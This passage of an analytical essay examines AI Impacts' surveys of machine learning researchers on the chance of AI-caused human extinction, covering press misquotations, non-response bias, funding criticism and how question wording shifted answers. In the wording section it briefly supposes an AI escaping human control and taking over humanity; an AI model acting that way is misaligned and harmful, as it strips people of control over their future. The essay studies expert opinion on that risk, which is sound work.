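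This weakens the comparison but doesn't make it useless. If the engineers admitted that they had no theory of flight and had picked 10% because they had nothing better, most passengers would still refuse to board. Not knowing whether a plane is safe can be as good a reason to refuse as knowing it has a defect. This weaker point is enough to support the essay's conclusion that companies should move more slowly, but the comparison doesn't give the 10% figure the authority of an engineering estimate.

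Giansiracusa also thought that AI experts had a motive to exaggerate. He argued that airlines gain nothing by telling passengers that flying is dangerous, whereas AI companies profit from an "aura of omnipotence". This suspicion is reasonable when a chief executive publicly warns that the company's product could end the world, but it is harder to apply to conference authors who filled in a questionnaire about AI progress, many of whom had no product to sell. He allowed that experts might deceive themselves into believing AI is more powerful than it is. If many did, we would expect them to have high hopes for AI too, yet the median probability given to an "extremely good" outcome had halved since 2016.

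The plane comparison also omits AI's possible benefits. A passenger who refuses to board loses a trip and can take another plane. On average, the same respondents gave a 14% chance to an extremely bad outcome and a 24% chance to an extremely good one. Whether the chance of the good outcome makes up for the risk of the bad one is a moral question, and people who never chose to take that risk may answer it differently from those who expect to profit.

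### A wording that the data support

The claim can be repaired in two ways. One is to keep the 10% and describe the outcome as Holt did:

In a 2022 survey of authors from two leading machine learning conferences, nearly half of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. About one in six of those invited took part.

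The other is to keep the focus on extinction and lower the number:

Half of the machine learning researchers who answered a 2022 survey said there was at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

The second sentence is short enough for a newspaper, and it is true for both versions of the extinction question, because everyone who gave at least 10% on the loss-of-control version also gave at least 5%. It would have been nearly as striking as the original, since people would also refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing.

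Combining the survey's questions also produces an inaccurate claim. The 48% figure comes from the five-outcome question, but writers can easily attach it to the separate question about extinction and disempowerment because both appear on the same results page.

### Quotations from 2024 to 2026

When AI Impacts released the results of its 2023 survey in January 2024, 5% replaced 10% as the number in the headlines. Zeff wrote in Gizmodo, in *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, that in a survey, "the leading AI scientists" put the chance that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity at 5%. This presents the median of widely varying guesses as a conclusion the researchers reached together.

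Semafor reported that a majority of the researchers "thought there was a 5% chance" of an existential threat. It should have said "at least a 5% chance", because the majority also includes anyone who gave a higher answer, such as 40%. Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) worded this better. It reported that most respondents saw "a 5% or greater chance" of an extinction-level event, and it explained that the respondents had published at six leading conferences. Its one clear error was to call the machine a superintelligence, when the survey had asked about HLMI, a less demanding standard.

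Advocates have sometimes quoted the surveys more carefully than journalists have. The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a page called *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* that keeps the survey's phrase, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The page then quotes scientists by name, including Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2024 put his personal estimate of the existential threat at more than 50%.

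By September 2026 the aeroplane comparison was in use again, but without the survey. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post with more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team studying how to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

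This comparison fits its subject better than the one from 2023, because Hubinger works on safety at a company that builds the technology and the planes he describes are future ones. The estimate is his own, so response rates don't matter, but it also doesn't show what his profession thinks. Axios added that inside a laboratory, 10% can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty", which was half of Giansiracusa's objection. Some people also took Hubinger's warning for marketing, which was the other half, as Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

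## The 2023 survey of 2,778 authors and its reception

About six months after the claim about "half of AI researchers" had spread through the press, AI Impacts put nearly the same questions to a much larger group. Grace ran the survey between 5 and 24 October 2023 with Julia Fabienne Sandkühler of the University of Bonn and several others. In the fourteen months since the previous survey, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, many people had signed two open letters about AI safety, and governments had started working on regulation.

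### Six venues instead of two

In response to complaints about the small 2022 sample, Grace and colleagues invited everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of six venues: three machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI), and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, of which about 1,600 did not work. Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

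The team first tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen authors and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money responded at a much higher rate, so the team made everyone else the same offer, with the option of giving the money to charity. If every respondent claimed the reward, the payments totaled about $139,000.

Most of the questions were the same as in 2022. The main change on extinction was a third version of the question, which added "within the next 100 years" to the general version and so met Weiss-Blatt's objection about the missing time frame. Each respondent still saw only one version, but even the smallest group had 655 answers, at least four times as many as either group in 2022. The team also registered its analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

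### A smaller group of very worried researchers

This time 2,704 people answered the five-outcome question.

| Outcome | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 20% | 25% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |

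The median for "extremely bad" was 5% for the third time, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Chance in sampling can't plausibly explain a drop of ten points, because the standard error of the difference is only

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 559 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 2,704) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

It is less clear that researchers' concern had fallen. Some of the drop might come from the four new venues. Grace and colleagues state that authors from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample, but the detailed comparison in their appendix covers only predicted dates. Some of the drop might also come from fewer people quitting the survey. About a quarter of participants did not answer the five-outcome question in 2022, compared with 3% in 2023, so the 2022 figure would have been too high if those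 who quit were mostly unworried. But if either explanation were right, answers to the extinction question should have fallen too, and they hardly changed.

Forecasts of when HLMI would arrive changed far more. The combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 date of 2060, which AI Impacts had first published as 2059 and later recalculated. The date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Researchers expected HLMI much sooner but did not put a higher probability on disaster, which is further evidence against using forecasts of when HLMI will arrive to measure how dangerous researchers think it is.

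### "At least" or "greater than" 10%

In the abstract of their October 2025 journal article, Grace and colleagues reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The 38% comes from the five-outcome question, and the three versions of the extinction question gave figures from 41% to 51%. But in the section on extinction, they wrote that the same 41% to 51% estimated a "greater than 10%" chance. Only the first description includes respondents who answered exactly 10%, which is a common answer.

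The answers to the loss-of-control version show that "at least 10%" is correct. The median of the 661 answers was exactly 10%, so the 331st answer, counting from the lowest, was 10%. The 51% amounts to about 340 people. If all of them had answered more than 10%, only about 320 people would have answered 10% or less, and the 331st answer would have been higher than 10%. The January 2024 preprint already contained the same error.

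A table in the appendix has a more serious problem. It groups respondents by how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. According to the table, 34% of the 621 who had thought little about them and 71% of the 1,113 who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%. That makes about 1,000 people. But only about 1,020 of all 2,704 respondents gave 10% or more, so almost none of the other 970 could have done so. The next table lists a median of 5% for those who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. The 71% figure should be checked against the raw data before anyone uses it.

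### What advocates seldom quote

Most respondents were optimists on balance. Good outcomes seemed likelier than bad ones to 68% of them. This doesn't mean that they saw no danger, since 48% of these optimists also gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%. Multiplying the two shows that they made up a third of all respondents:

0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33

58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and more than half of those respondents expected AI to turn out well. Among respondents who expected AI to turn out badly, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

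Many respondents also doubted that public fears were well informed. The team asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 44% answered "to a large extent" and 11% "almost entirely", for a total of 55%, slightly below the 59% of 2022. The team did not specify whose concerns or which risks it meant. A respondent could think that most people get their ideas about AI from films and still see a 5% chance of catastrophe for different reasons.

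Respondents were divided on Stuart Russell's argument about misdirected goals. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 54% called this problem very important or one of the most important in the field. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, while 39% thought it equally valuable and 30% less valuable, down from 63% in 2016. The survey therefore doesn't support moving researchers to this problem, or the view that it is less valuable to work on than others.

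Few respondents supported stopping or drastically slowing AI. The survey took place in October 2023, seven months after the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. In one question, 675 respondents chose the speed of progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, assuming any change affected all projects equally. 5% chose "much slower", 30% chose "somewhat slower", 27% chose the current speed, and 38% wanted faster progress.

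Respondents also worried more about other risks than about extinction. The team listed eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. Of the respondents, 86% said that false information, such as faked videos, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The manipulation of public opinion came second, at 79%. In a chart that orders the scenarios from most to least extreme concern, a powerful AI that causes a catastrophe because its goals are wrong comes seventh. However, a scenario can deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be terrible. False information is already common, so a respondent could rank it first and still think that a catastrophe would be far worse.

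### What sceptics seldom quote

Seventy per cent of the 1,329 people who answered the question wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and about half of these wanted "much more", while 8% wanted less. As in earlier years, the survey defined safety research broadly enough to include work unrelated to extinction. Half of the respondents also saw a new example, about reducing bias in AI systems, but their answers did not differ noticeably from the others'.

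In the survey, 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. This is relevant to the risk of human extinction because it is hard to correct a machine's goals without knowing why it acts as it does.

These results conflict with the idea that AI researchers regard the whole subject as a distraction. If the random groups who answered the two questions held similar views, at least a quarter of respondents would have both blamed public concern on misunderstandings, as 55% did, and wanted more safety research, as 70% did.

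### The headlines of January 2024

AI Impacts announced the results in January 2024 with a list of six findings. The first two were about dates and the third was about extinction. AI Impacts correctly reported that the median respondent gave a probability of 5% or more, and that a third to a half of participants gave 10% or more. The preprint's abstract also began with dates, but unlike the 2016 abstract, it included figures on extinction-level outcomes.

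Many editors led with the third finding. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that nearly 58% of the researchers "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". That 58% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. Someone who answered 1% also thinks that AI could cause a catastrophe, so the share who agreed with that statement was higher. It was at least 64%, the share who gave both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes a probability above zero.

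A friendlier account, Pillay's (2024) *TIME* profile *Katja Grace*, also has errors. Pillay wrote that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research", although 30% did not want it to have more priority. Pillay also reported that the date for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2027, was a decade earlier than in the previous survey. It was two years earlier, and the date for a 50% chance moved more. Grace told *TIME* that without the surveys people might judge the field by "the loudest five AI researchers on Twitter".

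The most prominent criticism was Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The article quotes researchers who suspected a bias towards alarm, but it does not show that the survey exaggerated the risks, as the headline claims. Two of them, Tom Dietterich and Tim van Erven, objected to the questions. Van Erven also thought that speculation about extinction drew attention away from more urgent problems. Grace replied that AI researchers' worries about existential risk should have "at least one survey", though not to the exclusion of everything else. Most of the survey's eleven scenarios do concern the kinds of harm her critics wanted people to discuss.

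### Who paid for the survey

Scientific American also reported that AI Impacts had received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and increasingly sees AI as one of the main threats to humanity. The preprint lists one funder of the 2023 survey, Open Philanthropy. The journal version also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants with the help of the investor Jaan Tallinn. Grace and colleagues thanked Tallinn and Max Tegmark, who had publicised the 2022 result in *TIME*, for help with the research.

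In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt had raised the same objection to the 2022 survey. In June 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, pledged up to $250,000 for a new round of the survey. The exchange collapsed that November, and AI Impacts changed its acknowledgement to say that the fund had encouraged the project but had not paid for it in the end. Weiss-Blatt also quoted Grace's own view that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity". She compared AI Impacts' research on AI safety to vaccine safety research by an opponent of vaccines.

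Grace told Scientific American that she could hardly avoid criticism for being an effective altruist. But she said she had written what she considered one of the best pieces against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct, and she described her colleagues' beliefs as "more all over the place than people think". In her October 2025 answers to critics for AI Impacts, she added that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so nobody needs to please a particular donor. She also argued that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce non-response bias, and that it would be strange to spend some $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce it on purpose.

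These arguments work against a charge of deliberate distortion, but less well against the more plausible suspicion that funders and researchers who share a worry will ask about it and let it shape how they present the answers. Easy access to funding doesn't rule this out, because the funding may be easy to get precisely because the funders care about extinction.

But a shared outlook can't have changed what respondents typed. AI Impacts has published the questionnaire and the anonymised answers, and critics such as Weiss-Blatt have used the data. If the funders had any influence, it would be on the choice and wording of the questions and on which findings the team emphasised. Readers can judge all of these without knowing who paid for the survey.

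### The missing ethics conferences

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, thought that six venues were still too few. She told Scientific American that the survey left out conferences explicitly about ethics and AI, such as FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), which she considered the top venues for the subject.

Grace comes closest to replying in a footnote to her answers to critics. There AI Impacts explains that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are widely regarded as the leading machine learning conferences and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* as the leading journal, while AAAI and IJCAI rank slightly lower but cover more of AI. This explains why the six belong on the list, but not why prestige in machine learning should determine who is asked about AI's effects on humanity.

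The omission doesn't matter if the survey is meant to find out whether the people who develop AI are worried, because researchers who publish technical papers are the right group to ask. But people who study AI's social effects have at least as good a claim to be included if the aim is to get the best available judgement of what AI will do to society.

Adding authors from the two specialised conferences would probably not have changed the headline figure. About 1,560 of the 2,704 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Making them a minority would have taken more than 420 additional respondents, all answering below 5%. At a response rate of 15%, the team would have had to invite about 2,800 more authors, which is probably more than the two conferences could supply in a year. Other answers, such as which of the eleven scenarios deserve most concern, could have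 changed more, depending on how strongly these authors disagreed with the rest.

### The survey run in 2024

Grace led a fourth survey in 2024. On 31 October 2025, she published her answers to critics, saying that the new survey's results were "coming soon" and that she wanted to clear up misunderstandings about the method first.

AI Impacts has since published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The respondents had again published at leading AI venues, but there were 43% fewer of them than in 2023. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, since its own previous survey had 2,778 participants.

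## Whether the people who replied were representative

In 2023, AI Impacts sent survey invitations to 18,459 working email addresses, and about 85% of the recipients did not respond. The published figures are accurate for the whole group only if the people who did not respond have views similar to those of the 2,778 who did.

### What follows from the response rate alone

For any share, such as the share who gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%, non-response bias produces an error of this size:

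error = proportion who did not reply × (share among respondents − share among non-respondents)

Suppose 70% of people answer a survey, and those who don't are 30 percentage points less likely to hold some opinion. The survey then overstates the opinion's popularity by 0.30 × 30 = 9 points. If only 15% answer but the gap is 5 points, the error is 0.85 × 5 ≈ 4 points. A survey with a lower response rate can therefore be more accurate, although for any given gap, a lower rate produces a larger error.

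In 2023, 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 10%. Without any assumption about the people who didn't reply, the share among everyone invited could be as low as

0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × 0% ≈ 6%

or as high as

0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × 100% ≈ 91%

Anyone who gives a narrower range is relying on evidence or guesswork about the non-respondents.

Even the 6% is informative. It amounts to about 1,000 people with recent papers at leading venues, which is enough to show that some practitioners are worried, whatever the others think. The claim that the typical researcher sees at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome is much more exposed. Among respondents, 58% gave 5% or more. For half of everyone invited to have done so, the share among non-respondents must be at least

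(50% − 0.15 × 58%) / 0.85 ≈ 49%

If non-respondents were only about nine points less likely than respondents to give 5% or more, the claim would be false, though the true median might still be 3% or 4%.

The gap between respondents and non-respondents would have to be far bigger for serious worry to be rare. Among respondents, 38% gave a chance of at least 10%. For the share among all invited researchers to be below one in ten, no more than about 5% of non-respondents could have given an answer that high. People's fears would need to have very strongly influenced whether they answered.

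### What the invitation gave away

People's fears are most likely to affect whether they answer a survey if they know what it is about before they decide. The 2023 invitation emails therefore described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. A researcher who took this description at face value had no reason to base the decision to take part on their views about extinction.

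The emails did not fully hide the survey's topic, because they named members of the team and their affiliations and linked to earlier surveys. In her answers to critics for AI Impacts, Grace argues that the linked pages do not emphasise extinction. On one of them, the 2022 results page, extinction appears in the second point of the summary, below a long account of the methods. By October 2023, many researchers could also have read about the 2022 survey in a newspaper. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that this attention made people increasingly likely to recognise the survey.

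The median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in both 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts, and 2023. The mean was 9% in both years. If recognition had drawn in worried people, these figures should have risen as the surveys became famous. That they didn't is fairly good evidence against a large effect, unless researchers in general became less worried over the same period and cancelled it out.

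Grace's trial of different logos in 2022 bears on the same suspicion. One logo was that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which many researchers would associate with fear of AI. Every combination got a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders roughly doubled it. When she varied the affiliations in the text, Oxford did especially well and Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly, but she attributed this to chance. She warns that this was not a careful experiment. She wanted more replies, so she sent small batches, changed other parts of the email at the same time and concentrated on the versions that seemed promising.

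The trial makes it unlikely that any of these logos greatly changed the number of replies, but a logo could still have changed who replied. If it attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptics, the response rate would stay the same but the answers would become more alarming. Detecting this would require comparing the answers given under each logo.

Some people saw questions before deciding whether to respond. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third page mentions extinction. Tom Dietterich may have been one of them. He told Scientific American that he had declined after reading the questions, many of which he thought reflected an "AI-doomer" perspective.

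If all 492 had answered the question and given "extremely bad" less than 5%, the share of people who gave it at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, and the share who gave it at least 10% would fall from 38% to 32%. The median would then be just below 5%. This is an extreme assumption, because many of the 492 probably left before the third page.

### Who was more likely to reply

Grace's team also compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They used public information to guess each person's gender, region, citations, year of starting a PhD, and whether the person worked in industry or at a university. The table shows the four largest differences they reported and what they found about each group's opinions.

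| Group | How likely its members were to take part | How its answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| People in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median for an extinction-level outcome was 5%, as in universities |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited | 59% gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, compared with 58% of all respondents |
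| People from Asia | 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited | Median for an extinction-level outcome was 10%, compared with 5% for Europe and North America |

Correcting for these differences would change little. Women made up only about one in ten of each sample, so even if all the missing women had replied and given low answers, the shares would have fallen by three or four points at most. More replies from Asia would probably have raised the estimates of the danger.

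Margaret Mitchell ignored her invitation to the survey, as she generally does when strangers email her to ask for more work. She told Scientific American that people with less email, who are therefore more junior, were more likely to reply, which might reduce the "amount of wisdom" in the answers. As she had predicted, much-cited authors replied less often, but those who did reply were no less worried than everyone else.

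Experience may matter more than citations. Among people who had spent at least five years in their current field, 54% gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%. The share was 51% among those with at least ten years and 48% among those with at least twenty, which puts the median for the most experienced group below 5%. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect, which fits the citation figures better than the figures for experience. But among respondents who had started a PhD by 2003, and so had also been in research for at least twenty years, 55% gave 5% or more.

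The comparison can only correct for traits that appear on a researcher's website, and worry about AI seldom does. Larger samples would not fix this. Suppose two men of the same age work in the same laboratory and have the same number of citations. One finds questions about the distant future fascinating and answers the survey, while the other finds them silly and deletes the email. If this happened everywhere, the two samples would match on gender, region and seniority, but the results would still be wrong.

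Not all of the survey's known critics behaved like the second man. Dietterich refused because of the questions, Mitchell never got as far as reading them, and Tim van Erven took part but later regretted it. To find out how common Dietterich's reason was, AI Impacts added a link to its 2024 invitation that let people explain why they were declining. Only twelve of the tens of thousands invited did so. Two of them mentioned consequences they wanted to prevent, namely advocacy for slowing AI down and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

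Grace thinks such motives could account for about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the figure is that high. If it was 10% in 2023, if these people would all have given an "extremely bad" outcome a probability below 5%, and if the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, then about 53% of everyone invited would have given 5% or more. The median would still be at least 5%, but twelve volunteers are weak evidence for the 10% figure. Grace also notes, writing for AI Impacts, that people who say they have no time might have made time if the subject had concerned them more.

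### Respondents who had hardly thought about it

Another suspicion is that the respondents include many people who work on preventing an AI catastrophe. Grace concedes that such people are probably more likely to take part. A few of them wrote to her to check that their colleagues had been invited. She sets an upper limit on the number of such respondents using a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the highest answer, "a great deal", described in the questionnaire as a particular interest.

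That is too few to have produced the median. Even if every one of them gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, removing them all would leave

(58 − 10) / (100 − 10) ≈ 53%

of the remaining respondents at 5% or more.

A second check leaves out many more people and supports the survey more than any other test. AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median for an extinction-level outcome was also 5%. Hardly anyone in this group can have taken the 15-minute questionnaire because of a long-held fear of AI, so the check rules out the theory that activists created the 5% median.

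Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject had a median answer of 9% on the extinction question. If such people were more likely to reply, the published means and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% would be too high, even if the median was right.

However, even the respondents who had hardly thought about the subject chose to answer. Another researcher with just as little interest might have closed the email at the words "the future of AI progress" because he thinks all long-range forecasts are worthless. He might have answered 0%, but comparing respondents with one another cannot show what non-respondents would have said.

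### Whether a typical response rate is good enough

Grace and colleagues defend the 15% response rate as normal for a large survey of experts. They cite a 2003 guide for industry by Hamilton, who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys and lower rates for surveys sent to more people. The expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people is about 10%. AI Impacts adds that O'Donovan and colleagues got only 4% when they surveyed AI researchers by similar methods in 2025.

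The 2022 survey compares less well because its 17% response rate is well below Hamilton's median. The 10% benchmark does not apply because AI Impacts contacted only 4,271 people that year.

These comparisons are good evidence that the team wasn't careless. It offered payment, sent an advance notice and at least four reminders, and got about the same response rate as other surveys emailed to thousands of strangers. But the comparisons don't address bias, because the other surveys may have been biased too. The risk of bias also depends on the subject. Most customers who ignore a company's email about a delivery are probably just busy. But when a survey asks whether a danger deserves to be taken seriously, people may refuse to spend fifteen minutes on it because of their opinion on that question, as Hubert Dreyfus did in the Oxford poll.

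### People who left midway

People who start a survey and don't finish it can also bias the results, but they are easier to study because they leave some answers. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished. Grace calculated for AI Impacts that the true medians for both types of question would still be 5% in the worst case, where the 5% who didn't finish were the least worried people and the least worried 5% of those who reached the extinction question skipped it.

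In the 2022 survey, the source of the claim about "half of AI researchers", 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished. The questionnaire that AI Impacts published helps show where the others stopped. The first of its seven parts is about dates, and the second is about whether AI could suddenly speed up technological progress. The third contains the five-outcome question, where the word "extinction" first appears.

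Grace and colleagues counted 559 answers to that question, which mentioned extinction. About 179 people had therefore quit the survey before answering it, and only about 23 quit afterwards. Some of the 179 may have reached the third part, read the words "human extinction" and closed the page. We can't tell from the totals how many did so and how many quit because they were tired of estimating when machines would replace truck drivers and surgeons.

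The table shows what the 2022 results would be if everyone who left had been less worried than everyone who stayed. It counts everyone who left as answering below 10% when calculating the shares, and 0% when calculating the means.

| 2022 result | Published | If everyone who left was unworried |
|---|---|---|
| Share who gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | 48% | 36% |
| Share who gave at least 10%, loss-of-control version | 50% | 37% |
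| Median, general version | 5% | Between about 1% and 5% |
| Median, loss-of-control version | 10% | Between about 1% and 10% |
| Mean, general version | 15.7% | 11% |
| Mean, loss-of-control version | 20.5% | 15% |

The new medians are ranges because nobody has published the exact answers needed to calculate them. If 27% of people belong at the bottom of the list, the median for the whole group is the answer about 32% of the way up among the rest. Grace and colleagues give only the distance between the lower and upper quartiles, the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up, which was 19 points for the general version and 29 for the loss-of-control version. The lower quartile was probably 1% in both cases, since people like round numbers and that would put the upper quartiles at 20% and 30%.

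On these assumptions, the medians could fall a long way, but the means would still be above 10%.

The truth was probably much closer to the published figures, because answers to the extinction question hardly changed in 2023, when almost everyone finished the survey. The mean answers that year were 16.2% for the general version and 19.4% for the loss-of-control version. The 48% from the five-outcome question is less reliable, because that figure fell to 38% in 2023.

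The dates respondents gave also provide some evidence about the people who left. About 660 respondents gave usable dates for HLMI or the full automation of labour in 2022, so roughly a hundred of them never answered the five-outcome question. If their dates were much later than everyone else's, sceptics were probably more likely to leave. Even then, their dates would be a poor guide to how dangerous they thought HLMI would be.

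### How to find out what the others think

Grace has suggested a better test, paying some people far more than $50 and estimating the effect. Offering everyone more money would raise the response rate, but it would be expensive and would not isolate the views of people who had been reluctant. A cheaper design would be to pick 400 people at random from those who had ignored the ordinary invitation and every reminder, and offer each $500 to complete the same survey, with the same vague description.

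If 70% accepted, the team would have 280 answers for $140,000, about as much as the rewards for the whole 2023 survey. It could then combine the two groups in proportion to their numbers. Suppose that 40% of the reluctant group gave "extremely bad" at least 5%. The estimate for everyone invited would be

0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 40% ≈ 43%

and the typical researcher would turn out to be less worried than the survey had suggested. The standard error for 280 answers is about 3 points, small enough to tell a share of 40% from one of 58%. Some people would still refuse, but the range that is possible without any assumptions would shrink from 85 points to about 26.

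Paying people to reply would attract some researchers more than others. A doctoral student has more reason to accept $500 than a well-paid researcher in industry, and people in industry were already less likely to reply. Someone who objects to the survey on principle may refuse any sum. The team would therefore have to check who had accepted, and might need to offer some groups more.

Data already collected in past surveys could give a first indication of whether the people who didn't reply were less worried. About half of the 2022 respondents answered only after reminders. If they were much less worried than those who answered early, the people who never answered might be less worried still. The 2023 pilot, which at first offered payment to only one of two groups, could also help. If payment brought in people who cared less about the subject, the two groups' answers should differ. Only replies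 from the first few days would be useful for this comparison, because the team later offered payment to both groups.

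## What the extinction questions asked and how wording changed the answers

The results would depend on how the survey questions were worded even if every researcher AI Impacts invited had replied. Since 2022, all of AI Impacts' figures on extinction-level outcomes have come from the five-outcome question and the three versions of the extinction question. These four wordings differ in what respondents had to assume, which disasters counted and the period covered.

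### The four wordings

In the wording AI Impacts published, the five-outcome question begins, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity "in the long run", the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The extinction question has no such instruction. Each version begins "What probability do you put on", names a possible cause, and continues "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table shows how the versions differ and the answers Grace and colleagues received in 2023.

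| Version | Cause | Period | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | Any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | Any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus that kills everyone. This counts under the general version, but arguably not under the loss-of-control version, because the AI did what its users wanted. An AI that escapes human control and takes over in 2200 counts under both of these versions, but not under the 100-year version. This holds even if the AI lets people live but permanently deprives them of any say in their future, because that outcome counts the same as extinction in every version.

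The general version is the broadest of the three, so its probability should be at least as high as either of the others. The 100-year version fits this rule, since its mean was about two percentage points lower and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% was six points lower.

The mean fell by only a ninth, though. Someone who expects dangerous machines by the middle of this century has little reason to lower their answer when the period ends in 2123. But someone who expects them around 2116, the combined forecast for the full automation of labour, should lower it a lot, because about half of the possible arrival dates would fall after the period ends. Since the drop was small, either most respondents placed nearly all of the danger within a century, or they were expressing a general sense of danger and paid little attention to the dates.

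### Why loss of control got the higher number

The loss-of-control version breaks the rule, with a median of 10% against 5% for the general version in both 2022 and 2023.

After the first of these surveys, chance was still a reasonable explanation. The 2023 answers make it a poor one. Using the standard deviations in the Grace and colleagues preprint, the standard error of the difference between the two means is

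√(26² / 661 + 23² / 1,321) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

and the actual difference was 3.2 points. If the wording had no effect, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one survey in a hundred. Taking both years together, the odds are about one in 600.

If all respondents had held settled, logically consistent opinions, the mean answer to the general version would have been at least as high as the mean answer to the specific one. The wording must have changed some of the answers, since random assignment makes it unlikely that two groups of this size held different views. No individual respondent gave contradictory answers, because each saw only one version.

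We can't tell from this which version's answer is closer to what the researchers would believe on reflection. If the representativeness heuristic influenced the answers, the 10% may be too high. But a vague phrase about "AI advances" may bring few dangers to mind, which would make the 5% too low.

Some respondents may also have read the general version more narrowly than AI Impacts intended. Respondents who would blame people for failing to control their machines may not regard "AI advances" as the cause. Their answers would then be consistent, but their answers to the general version would leave out what many people consider the main danger. AI Impacts could test these explanations by giving the same people both versions in random order and asking those who gave the specific version a higher probability why they did so.

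The effect is also smaller than it looks from the medians. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was only about four percentage points higher on the loss-of-control version than on the general version. Because so many people choose round numbers, this moved the median from 5% to 10%, while the mean was only a fifth higher. Much of the difference between the 10% in the 2023 slogan and the 5% in the 2024 headlines therefore comes from a few people whose answers were near the median.

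In her answers to critics for AI Impacts, Grace draws a more modest conclusion from the three versions, that respondents as a whole put the general risk at 5% or more. Each version had a median of at least 5%, and the risk from all causes at any time can't be smaller than the risk from one cause or within one century. Her conclusion holds however one resolves the inconsistency, provided that the answers reflect what people believe.

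### The same people gave two different numbers

Comparing the extinction question with the five-outcome question reveals a larger inconsistency, and here the same people answered both. In 2023 almost every respondent received the five-outcome question and one version of the extinction question. Their mean for an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%. Their mean for an extinction-level outcome, across the three versions, was

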